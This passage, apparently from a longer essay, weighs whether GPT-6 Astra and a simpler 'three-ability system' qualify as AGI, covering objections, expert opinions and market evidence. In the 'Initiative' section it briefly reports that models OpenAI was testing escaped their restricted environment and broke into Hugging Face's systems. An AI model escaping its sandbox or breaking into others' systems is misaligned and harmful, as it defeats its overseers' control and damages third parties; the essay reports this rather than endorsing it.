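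This objection mostly no longer applies to later systems. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that OpenAI staff spent much of the year painstakingly writing instructions to show its models the right way to do things at the company. Some of these instructions now make Astra's results worse, because the model finds better methods without them. Brockman has a product to sell, but his account is plausible, and he admits in it that much of the company's own work is now a hindrance. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 did depend heavily on its harness, but keeping the model's reasoning between requests is a general feature that nobody has to redesign for each game.

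*AGI is Here* dismisses a remaining gap as an engineering problem. The models of February 2026 couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but its author thought they could with a few weeks' work and "some advances in robotics". Those advances may take much longer than a few weeks. Todd gives a more general answer. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills, and that even if only the surrounding software were missing, we wouldn't have AGI until somebody built it. This is a good reason to deny that a system lacking only software is AGI, but not to deny that it is near AGI, because somebody might build the software very soon.

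#### Learning that lasts

Sloan concedes that the big models have an impressive "immediate" generality but says they lack the "eventual" generality of a diligent person. Someone who can't do your accounts today may be doing them well in a year. A system that retains nothing has the same extraordinary range of abilities on its hundredth day as on its first.

One reply to *AGI is Here* argued that making models bigger wouldn't give them lasting learning, and that a solution might take six months or six years. Another suggested that agents that update their own notes and instructions already have a weak form of it. Brockman agrees with the second view. He says that whether a system stores memories in its trained parameters or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that writing things down has worked far better than people would have predicted two years earlier.

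He is probably right about facts and preferences, but the doubt remains about skills that are hard to put into words, such as calming an angry client. For now this is the most serious objection to the three-ability system, because neither the system's description nor the general progress of AI resolves it.

#### Initiative

One of Zoellner's critics complained that none of the celebrated systems could decide for itself what to do or why. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't start things unprompted, but they deny that intelligence requires it. They argue that the Oracle of Delphi, which they say answered only when asked, would still have been intelligent if its answers were accurate. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks this argument is far too hasty. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations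 and pursue them as circumstances change.

Both sides have a point, because "goals" can mean two things. The first is a new goal that an agent sets in order to carry out an old one, as when it finds a train full and decides to look for a coach. Current agents set such goals constantly, and sometimes go too far. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The second is a project that nobody gave the agent, which today's agents rarely take up. An executive assistant has to do some of this, for instance by noticing that the employer's passport will expire before a trip. But a brilliant mathematician who only ever worked on other people's problems would be no less intelligent for it.

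#### Objections that later systems have answered

The table compares older objections with the best systems of December 2026.

| Objection | First made about | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gets simple sums and short chains of reasoning wrong | ChatGPT, 2022 | answered |
| needs experts to adapt it to each task | systems of 2022 | largely answered |
| often fails at simple web navigation | models of early 2026 | largely answered, though long office processes still cause trouble |
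| gives in to people who try to cheat it | models of early 2026 | much improved in OpenAI's tests, with little evidence from long use |
| can't manage anything that takes more than a few days | models of early 2026 | partly answered, for work with checkable results |
| doesn't learn from long experience | models of early 2026 | open, although notes help |
| misjudges how sure it should be | models of early 2026 | unclear |

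The three-ability system gets credit for only some of this progress. To finish small projects and errands, it must be able to do simple arithmetic and navigate websites. But its description doesn't include resisting scams or managing the work of redecorating a bathroom.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. At the briefing where he said this, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He had been vaguer in a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, saying that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

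Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman's claim is about history and is not a measurement. The first smartphone lacked most features of today's phones, but it began the smartphone era. Brockman may turn out to be right in the same way, but nobody can check yet.

Huang was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that in March Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post didn't mention that test. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically build such a company, but that this was hypothetical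 until somebody had done it.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research consultancy Forrester, quotes the critic Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial motive. Huang clearly does, since Nvidia sells the chips that trained Astra. That is a reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't make his claim false. Forrester also criticises Marcus, who had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* but in the argument with Huang turned to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Forrester thinks several of those tasks are closer to superintelligence. The criticism has some force, since nearly everyone would fail a test that requires an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

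Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. The AGI Society tried to address this with a comparison, published on 10 September, of proposals dating back to Turing's imitation game. They include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something that its designers can't explain from its design. For both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison cites evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra.

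The comparison also separates Astra from a more famous achievement, a proof that OpenAI announced within days of the launch and offered as a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. OpenAI says a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that software could check. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. That warning also applies to the commenter on Zoellner's post who added together the abilities of ChatGPT, AlphaCode and Imagen.

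Other experts disagreed about Astra largely because they were applying different standards.

| Who | View | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | AGI came with the first large language models | open-ended ability through language |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | sceptical | all human cognitive abilities |
| Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney | not established | none is stable enough to use |
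| Joscha Bach, AGI researcher | today's machines don't qualify | learning and reasoning well from far less data |
| Ben Goertzel, AGI researcher | lacks a creative spark | originality |
| Basil Halperin, economist | "absolutely" not AGI | the versatility of an educated adult |
| Stefan Bauschard, education writer | proto-AGI | human-level ability across real life |

Walsh made the most testable prediction. He told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) he was confident that people would find simple tasks that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. He is probably right. But the blind accountant also fails at things an eight-year-old can do, so a few such failures wouldn't show that the three abilities aren't enough. That would take many failures, in abilities that have no good substitute.

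Johnson argues that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to support a judgement, and concludes that Astra hasn't been shown to be AGI. The same argument would prevent anyone from showing that it isn't. Her stronger point is that a high score on one benchmark can't by itself prove that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence. ARC Prize has said the same about its own test.

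Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself. Requiring a machine to do something Goertzel can't is stricter than most definitions of AGI, which a machine would easily satisfy if it could do everything he can.

Halperin also suggests looking at financial markets. If investors expected AI to raise economic growth sharply, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Roytburg reports that they had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but that Astra's release added very little. This is good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth. It is weaker evidence about whether Astra is AGI, because businesses could take years to reorganise around a machine even if it had an adult's full range of abilities.

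### What this implies for a weaker system

Astra can code small projects, act across the web and understand images, so anyone who denies that Astra is AGI must also deny that these three abilities are enough. Someone who accepts that Astra is AGI can still deny that they are enough, because Astra might qualify through one of the many other things it does, such as working out unfamiliar games or solving very hard mathematics problems.

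Brockman's and Huang's claims give almost no support for calling the three-ability system AGI. The three models Brockman had in mind were all far more capable than the system's description requires, and agents with the three abilities existed before any of them. In this dispute, only those who think language was enough, like Agüera y Arcas, would clearly call the system AGI.

The critics' verdicts are less conclusive on whether the system is near AGI. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI", meaning that it is close to AGI, because of its computer use, rapid learning and persistent reasoning. Of these, the three-ability system is certain to have only computer use.

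It is also unclear how well the system has to use a computer. On the weekend after Astra's launch, Halperin asked the older GPT-5.6 to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify, the kind of errand the three-ability system is supposed to handle. It succeeded, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours".
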